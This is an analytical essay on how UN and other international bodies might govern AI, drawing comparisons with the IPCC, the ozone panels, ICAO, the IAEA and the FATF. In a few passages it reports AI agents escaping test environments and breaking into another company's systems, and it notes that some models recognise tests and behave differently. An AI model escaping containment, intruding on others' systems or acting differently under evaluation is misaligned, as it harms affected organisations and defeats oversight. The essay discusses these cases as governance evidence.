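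3. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. The volume on physical science alone received about 78,000.
4. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing it.

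Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of these summaries with the published versions. Government review and approval made the summaries 17 to 53 per cent longer across recent reports. In a summary that the researchers tracked through every stage, the authors had made most of the changes before the final meeting, mainly to improve clarity and rigour. Text tended to shrink only where governments could not agree on a politically sensitive subject.

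That happened in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed almost 75 per cent of the text on that subject from the summary. They also deleted charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. Government approval seems to do little harm to most of a summary but a lot to the parts about who should act. In an AI report, those might be the passages comparing American and Chinese developers.

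Researchers disagree about whether government involvement makes the science more influential. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 2004 that governments listen more to scientists who have built a consensus free of political control, and he thought the IPCC's design controlled scientists too tightly. But Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), found that to be influential, an assessment must be scientifically credible and its users must also see it as relevant and fair, which often means involving them.

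The IPCC's influence is easiest to trace in particular decisions. A week after the IPCC published its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019 Parliament adopted net zero by 2050. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment, but nobody knows how high they would be without the IPCC.

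### Why the ozone panels achieved more

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years in light of current science. Three expert panels supply the evidence, one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and costs. Governments don't approve the panels' summaries line by line.

The ozone panels' findings also go to a meeting that can act on them. If members fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

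The Montreal Protocol's panels had an easier problem than the IPCC does. A small number of companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes became available quickly, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a scientific review found that the ozone layer was thinning over populated areas. The company could expect to sell the replacements. An AI developer would probably not respond to a UN report in the same way unless it had a safer product to sell.

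Even so, the ozone experts sometimes came under industry pressure. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau describes how American growers and their government fought to keep methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. For 2005, the year rich countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its earlier consumption. The technical committee that reviewed the requests relied heavily on applicants for information about the alternatives.

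### Who sits on the UN's AI panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the Scientific Panel, according to the UN. When the General Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the people Guterres had chosen, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with two abstentions (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*).

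Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its members, objecting that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him separately.

Four of the Panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Oweke considers this a threat to the Panel's independence from the industry (Council on Foreign Relations). The four sit on the Panel as nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, while the two American members are university professors. The limit of two members per nationality therefore doesn't limit how many can come from American companies, although no single company can have more than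 two.

The four members may have more influence than their number suggests, even though the other 36 can outvote them, because few of their colleagues have worked inside a company that trains frontier models. None of the 40 works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The members who do work for developers presumably cannot reveal their employers' secrets, so the Panel gets little of their inside knowledge despite accepting their conflict of interest.

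Salesforce's chief scientist is on the Panel, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs the ITU's separate AI for Good Global Commission, according to Common Dreams.

### The first report and the dispute over it

The Panel wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The United Nations (2026) released it on 1 July and expects a first comprehensive report in 2027. By comparison, Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. No government edited the Panel's text. Drafting staff from the United Nations University, a UN research body, took instructions on content from the Panel.

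The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. They design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on several subjects, including the effect of AI on jobs and whether governance measures work.

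A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They found no evidence of capture but thought the Panel had given outsiders too little information to rule it out. The Panel's report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, but does not give the amounts or any conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report contains no individual declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

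This is their best criticism and the easiest to answer, because the Panel could publish the declarations without a new mandate. Britain made a similar request in February, urging the members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. The founding resolution left those rules to the Panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance, while rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

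Tucker and colleagues also object that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus". Members affirm their broad agreement, but readers cannot tell where they differ or how sure they are. To show how sure its members are, the Panel could adopt the IPCC's standard vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

The complaint that the Panel relies on developers' evidence is only partly fair. The opening chart in its report uses scores compiled by Epoch AI, an independent research group, but OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the chart's three tests, so the chart is not fully independent of developers. The report also has substantial passages on children, jobs, human rights and languages that AI systems handle badly, which makes the criticism that it neglects everyday harms in favour of catastrophic risks less convincing.

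*How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the definition of AI in the Panel's report leaves out the people who design and train it. The definition does describe AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, and it doesn't mention who builds them. But the Panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, which makes it clear enough who is responsible.

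According to Ahmed, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest over the Panel's ties to AI companies' funders. This does not show that anyone changed a finding, but without published declarations readers have little way to judge.

In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) sought a compromise between government approval and complete separation. Under their text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), experts would have drafted the annual report, and a separate advisory council would have reviewed it and added footnotes. Readers could then have seen a government's objection without any change to the scientists' sentences. The Assembly did not create such a council, so the Panel avoids deletions like those made in Berlin but has no procedure that commits governments to its findings.

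### The International AI Safety Report

Another group also does the Panel's kind of work. Governments at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and Britain provides the secretariat. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second. About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text.

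| Assessment | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word on the summary | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | An elected bureau, from nominations | Governments, line by line | Six to seven years |
| Ozone science panel | Co-chairs whom governments appoint | The scientists | Four years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and the organisers | The chair and writers | About one year |
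| Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General, with the Assembly's approval | The Panel | One year |

Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel's report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the claim that safety depends on developers' goodwill. The two reports therefore don't independently confirm each other, though both may be right.

The Safety Report has a narrower scope than the Panel, dealing mainly with the risks of general-purpose AI, and it began two years earlier. The Panel's advantage is its membership. The UN estimates that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their governments may be more willing to trust a report whose authors they voted to appoint than one that Britain organised, even if the evidence is the same.

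### Who knows enough to disagree with a developer?

Lall's claim that technical complexity protects a secretariat depends on the staff understanding the subject better than the people trying to influence them. That was true of the World Food Programme, whose managers knew more about moving grain than most diplomats did. In frontier AI, developers know more than governments and would know far more than a new UN secretariat, so complexity would protect the companies from the agency.

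Even a strong national regulator can depend on the companies it regulates for expertise. The FAA had engineers, legal powers and decades of experience, but it let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software that contributed to the plane's two fatal crashes. A UN body for AI would start with fewer engineers and no power to demand documents.

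The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows what the Panel can do when information is available. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI could not easily have kept the incident to itself. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the Panel might never have heard of it.

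Better access would reduce this dependence, though each kind has its own difficulty.

| Access | What outsiders could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release, with misuse filters off | Whether a model has dangerous abilities | Some models can recognise a test and behave differently |
| Examining a model's internal calculations | Whether it is hiding something during a test | Developers fear that somebody will steal the model |
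| Reading training records and incident logs | Whether a company has reported what it knows | The records contain trade secrets and may expose the company to lawsuits |
| Interviewing and recruiting developers' staff | Which risks the company takes seriously, and what to ask for | Developers pay far more than the UN, and recruits may keep financial ties to them |

Access to staff may matter more than the other three at first, because outsiders who have never trained a frontier model may not know which records to request. Recruits from developers would need to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employers. A few such recruits could tell when a developer's answer was evasive, even though they could not match its research department.

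A secretariat could also acquire knowledge that no developer has. The Panel notes in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If several developers had to report incidents to the secretariat in a common format, its staff could compare them across companies, as the WHO compares outbreaks across countries. Governments and developers would then need the secretariat for this knowledge, and Lall's argument would begin to apply.

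## What can each kind of UN AI body be expected to do?

A UN secretariat that compared incidents across developers would know things that governments could not easily learn elsewhere. The more successful agencies have usually had this advantage, and some have also had an income that no single member could cut off. Four other conditions recur in their histories: countries or companies outside the rules lose something, national authorities can punish violators, outsiders can observe what the rules cover, and the great powers gain from the arrangement or do not feel threatened by it.

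### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

Great-power opposition is the best predictor of failure. American threats helped to stall the IMO's carbon price, and the Security Council did little about North Korea while its permanent members disagreed. Opposition does much less harm to a body that only publishes. The climate panel, for example, can carry on without the US government. This predictor is easy to misuse, because after an agency fails, anyone can find a great power that felt threatened, so a fair forecast has to rely on what governments said and did beforehand.

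There is good evidence from several unrelated fields that exclusion works. Thai airlines lost routes, shipowners lost time in port, and countries outside the ozone treaty lost trade. Exclusion failed with Kyrgyzstan and with the tankers that carry sanctioned oil, neither of which much needed the markets that were closed to them. These failures support the explanation that exclusion works when its targets need the market they would lose.

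The best single study, by Mitchell, compared two rules in the same treaty, for the same tankers, and found that owners complied with the one that inspectors could check. The study comes close to a controlled experiment, but it covers only one industry. Iraq's secret enrichment programme also suggests that compliance depends on what inspectors can observe.

An agency that leaves enforcement to national regulators depends on those regulators being capable. This is partly true by definition, since weak regulators mean weak enforcement. ICAO's audits also show that governments find it easier to write aviation rules than to get known faults fixed.

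The evidence on a secretariat's own knowledge and income is the weakest. Lall's statistics come mostly from aid organisations, and WIPO is almost the only technical agency funded mainly by fees. The WHO's use of unofficial reports during SARS is better evidence for knowledge than anything available for income.

How much each condition matters depends on the body's task. An agency that met every condition except US support would still struggle to impose a binding rule on a hostile United States, whereas a scientific panel can do its work without any power to punish.

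### The forecasts

The forecasts below run to the end of 2031. The percentages are judgements based on the cases, and no formula lies behind them.

| Function | Closest precedent | Conditions that hold today | Most likely result | Chance | What would show the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | IPCC and the ozone panels | Great powers are not seriously threatened | The Scientific Panel or a successor still publishes every year, with no right to unpublished data | 80% | The General Assembly ends the Panel, or developers have to give it data |
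| Incident reporting | WHO outbreak reports | Great powers see some gain; some incidents are visible from outside | Voluntary exchanges, mostly about incidents that are already public | 75% | The United States and China accept a binding duty to report within a fixed time |
| Technical standards | ITU | Incompatible products lose customers; great powers tolerate narrow technical work | UN agencies publish useful standards, but none sets a shared pass mark for frontier AI | 85% | The United States, China and the EU all require the same UN test |
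| Certification of national regulators | ICAO's audits | A few national authorities can punish | No scheme closes a large market to countries that fail | 90% | A large market shuts out a country's AI because its regulator failed an international assessment |
| Inspection of computing power or training | IAEA | Large data centres are visible | No international inspectors enter American and Chinese frontier data centres | 90% | Both countries admit such inspectors, even once |

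### Scientific assessment

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the technology's risks and opportunities. The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of this work, although its members are individual experts and the commission would have been intergovernmental.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, collects the main objections to modeling an AI body on the IPCC. One is that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, while researchers still disagree about some of the basic risks of AI. Another is that climate scientists have plentiful data, whereas companies restrict access to much of the evidence on digital technology.

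The objection about timing is weaker than the one about restricted data. A panel can report disagreement, and the International AI Safety Report had already gone through two full editions before the Panel published anything. But neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to make developers hand over more data.

The Scientific Panel will probably survive its review. It costs little, no state has a formal veto over it, and most governments voted to appoint its members. Its influence is harder to predict. The ozone panels reported to a meeting that could tighten the limits on a chemical, while the Scientific Panel reports to a Global Dialogue that can only summarise its own discussion. The Panel's reports are therefore most likely to affect governments that have few AI experts and already want to act.

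### Incident reporting and the US–China channel

Rival governments have shown some interest in warning each other about AI incidents. President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

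ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which differs mainly in using "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or gives the UN a role. The WHO's outbreak rules, by contrast, have both criteria and deadlines.

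In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave more detail on what Washington wanted. He described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

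Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. Bessent said more specifically that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise is very hard to verify from outside. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

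The channel is still worth having because neither government wants to mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack by the other, and a warning that prevents this takes little effort. But a line is useful only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would help build that habit.

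A UN system could collect reports from many more countries. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Geoff Mulgan and colleagues for a Global AI Observatory, which would run a database of incidents in a standard format and a registry of the most important AI systems.

Counting incidents is difficult, however. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor that relies on news stories, so part of the increase must reflect greater press attention. The monitor also misses incidents that stay inside a company.

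Nuclear accidents are harder to hide than AI incidents. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Later that year, governments agreed a convention that requires a state to notify the countries an accident might affect, either directly or through the IAEA. An AI incident becomes visible abroad mainly when it damages somebody else's system, as when OpenAI's agents damaged systems at Hugging Face. A voluntary exchange would therefore deal mostly with incidents that are already public, unless governments first require developers to report the others domestically.

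### Technical standards

The leading UN proposal comes from the ITU, which would extend its work on AI from networks and video coding to agents' identities and model testing. The new standards would be voluntary for developers, like the existing ones.

Standards that help products work together have the best prospects, but developers already write many of them. The ITU may do better with standards for telephone networks, public services or purchasing by poorer countries, since its members already use its work in these areas.

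Rivalry between the United States and China makes a shared safety test for frontier AI much less likely. But governments could agree on how to carry out and document a test even if they disagree about what counts as a pass. Such an agreement would help a regulator in Brazil or Kenya compare two developers' results.

Trade law could make such standards more important. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade normally requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards. A voluntary AI standard could therefore gain legal weight without an AI treaty, much as food standards did in 1995. But the agreement covers goods, and frontier AI is mostly used as an online service, so the effect might be limited to products such as robots, cars and medical devices.

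### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed proposal for giving international AI rules some force. Governments would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI that could endanger the public. Each country would write these into law and regulate its own developers. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would then assess whether each country's regulator was doing its job, as ICAO does for aviation.

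Countries would punish failure through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop selling it AI chips. Certification could itself depend on enforcing these bans, so a country that went easy on an outsider could lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid punishing a violator, whereas they usually have to act together to punish one.

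The design has two advantages. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so the United States and China would not have to show their developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. Small countries could also ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which the scheme would regulate, but the proposal would still impose more on developers than voluntary commitments do.

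The trade penalty is the weak point, because it depends on which side needs the other more. Thailand needed passengers from Japan more than Japan needed Thai charter flights. If Japan banned American AI, its own companies would lose some of the best models available. American developers would lose revenue too, and the EU might be a large enough market to make them comply. But the US government would probably threaten to retaliate, as it did over the shipping carbon price.

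Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods to stop. If a carmaker had used an uncertified model to write some of its software, nothing about the car would reveal it. Trager and colleagues accept that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators that cannot rely on one another's standards. A ban on selling access to a model, or on exporting chips, would be much easier to enforce than a ban on everything a model had helped to make.

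Certification works only if countries have regulators strong enough to certify. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and China requires many services to register before they open to the public. The US government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements, so a certifying body might have to either fail the US, which has the leading developers, or write standards weak enough for it to pass.

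Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Leaders have since held several AI summits without agreeing on one. ICAO took more than fifty years after its founding treaty to introduce compulsory audits. A more realistic result by 2031 is that some allied governments accept one another's safety tests. This would spare developers from repeating the tests and could later become the core of a certification scheme.

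### Inspecting chips and training

OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate in 2023, but their short statement left out most of the practical details. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a method closer to nuclear safeguards. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

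Inspectors might need to sample surprisingly few chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and a developer secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is about 0.99 to the power *n*. Checking 230 chips gives them about a 90 per cent chance of catching the developer, and checking 460 raises it to about 99 per cent.

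The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the country has declared all of them. Inspectors who checked a perfect sample of declared chips would learn nothing about a hidden data centre, much as inspectors in Iraq learned nothing about enrichment in the next building. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, fourteen times the number in the example.

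Technology might solve part of this problem. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of AI chips with unique identifiers. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Politics is a bigger obstacle. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they added that the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

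Rivals have let in each other's inspectors before, without involving a UN agency. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and each then stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. They agreed to this only after both had decided they could give up the missiles. If the United States and China ever inspect each other's data centres, they are more likely to do so under a similar deal than through a UN body. A UN body might still inspect data centres in other countries that wanted to reassure their neighbours or buy restricted chips.

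### Where the comparisons break down

Agencies have found ways to keep technical rules up to date, but AI would make this much harder. ICAO typically takes about two years to develop and adopt a standard. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold in that time. If governments inspected only training runs that cost more than $100 million, a developer could match the performance of a $100 million model without inspection for about $10 million two years later and $1 million after four. A treaty would have to let a technical committee change the threshold quickly, by tacit acceptance or something faster.

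A more basic difference is that a stolen model can be copied any number of times, while stolen plutonium cannot. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, inspectors cannot recall it. Rules for such models therefore have to apply before release, whereas an aviation authority can ground an aircraft years after certifying it.

Having only a few frontier developers would make AI easier to inspect, though concentration is often presented as another reason why AI will be hard to govern. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large passenger jets, and aviation is among the best-regulated industries. The ozone treaty's members also benefited from having few producers to deal with. But the two governments with the most AI development to inspect are rivals, and either could in practice veto inspections.

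Military value makes the rivalry worse. Successful agencies have usually not regulated armed forces: the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and ITU members kept their freedom over military radio. Trager and colleagues likewise limit their proposal to civilian AI. But an army can use the same general-purpose model as a bank, so a government may see limits on civilian training as limits on its armed forces. A UN body could probably regulate how hospitals and banks use AI without facing this objection, but could hardly avoid it if it regulated the training of frontier models.

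Chips are the best reason to think nuclear comparisons have some value. They are physical objects, and a few companies control their supply. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs. Suppliers could refuse to sell to countries that do not accept inspections, as exporters of nuclear reactors generally do.

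That would work better if suppliers were not already restricting chip sales to compete with China. The United States tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance. The summit did not resolve the disputes over them, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips. A government that cannot buy the chips on any terms has no reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

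### Could a severe incident change everything?

These forecasts assume no disaster, and could prove too cautious if one happens. Governments drafted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents in less than a month in the summer of 1986 and adopted it in September. It came into force on 27 October, six months after Chernobyl exploded, and the great powers joined it. If agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test environments caused a long blackout in several countries, governments might act just as quickly.

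Governments would probably move furthest on reporting. The 1986 convention required them to share information but gave the IAEA no power to inspect reactor safety. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants did not come into force until ten years after the Chernobyl accident, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Switzerland proposed a stricter amendment to that treaty. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

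The record of epidemics is similar. SARS led governments to let the WHO raise the alarm without their permission, whereas the far deadlier COVID-19 brought smaller changes and led the agency's largest contributor to leave. The size of a disaster matters less than whether the great powers draw the same lesson from it. If the United States blamed a Chinese AI model for an attack, or China blamed an American one, cooperation could get worse.

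Preparation also matters, as Chernobyl showed. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, so negotiators could work from those after the explosion. Officials who want an AI reporting treaty could draft one now, even if no government is ready to sign it. After a severe incident, a binding duty to report would become much more likely than shown in the table. International inspections would also become more likely, but by a smaller amount unless the incident frightened both governments about their own developers.

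### Would a small club do better?

Many critics of the UN would start with a small group of capable governments. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members already agree on much. The best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Trager and colleagues used as a model alongside ICAO and the IMO. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, no founding treaty and a small secretariat in Paris.

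The FATF writes recommendations, and teams of officials from other countries assess how well each government applies them. The FATF then publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses and a shorter list of the worst cases, which includes North Korea and Iran. Banks check transactions with listed countries more carefully or refuse to handle them. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards, though most have no vote on the text.

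The lists have had visible effects. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, partly because of pressure from financial markets. In an International Monetary Fund study, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Investors may also have been reacting to the problems that put the country on the list, so the true effect of listing could be smaller.

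Countries change their laws more readily than they apply them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and procedures, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still applied them poorly. ICAO's audits show much the same gap. The FATF also has trouble with great powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on its black or grey list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

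The critics are right about speed and enforcement. The FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries eleven years after its creation, while ICAO took about five times as long to introduce compulsory audits. The port inspections that gave the IMO's rules some force also began with a group of 14 maritime authorities. Certification of AI regulators, if it happens, will probably start among governments that already test models or control the supply of chips.

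A club would still need the United States. Banks fear the FATF's lists partly because they need access to dollars, and an AI club without the United States would have few chips or frontier models to withhold. A club that included the United States but not China could set rules for its members and their customers, but could not stop Chinese developers from supplying everyone else. The FATF admitted China in 2007, once its rules were well established, and an AI club might also try to establish its rules before admitting China.

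### Would anyone accept rules from less than the whole world?

Defenders of the UN reply that a club's rules would lack legitimacy. The World Internet Conference makes this case in its report on AI safety, which calls for a UN-centred system. It argues that AI's risks cross borders and that countries at different levels of development have different priorities, so all of them should take part. Most of the report's contributors come from Chinese institutions and companies, and the argument suits Beijing's diplomacy. But many poorer countries also make this argument, with good reason, because they could lose access to AI under rules they had no part in writing.

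The FATF's record shows that governments will obey a club they regard as unfair if the consequences of disobeying are serious enough, though some pass the required laws and then do little with them. Universal membership doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Nearly every maritime country belongs to the IMO, but that did not protect its carbon price from opposition.

Legitimacy has mattered most for the text of the rules. The FAA's downgrades are easier to defend because they rest on ICAO's standards. The FATF gained some of the UN's authority in 2005, when the Security Council strongly urged all states to implement the FATF's recommendations. An AI club could enforce standards that a UN agency had adopted, or ask the UN to endorse its own. Governments outside the club would have better reason to accept those standards if they had helped to write them and if compliance brought benefits such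 as chips, training or access to models.
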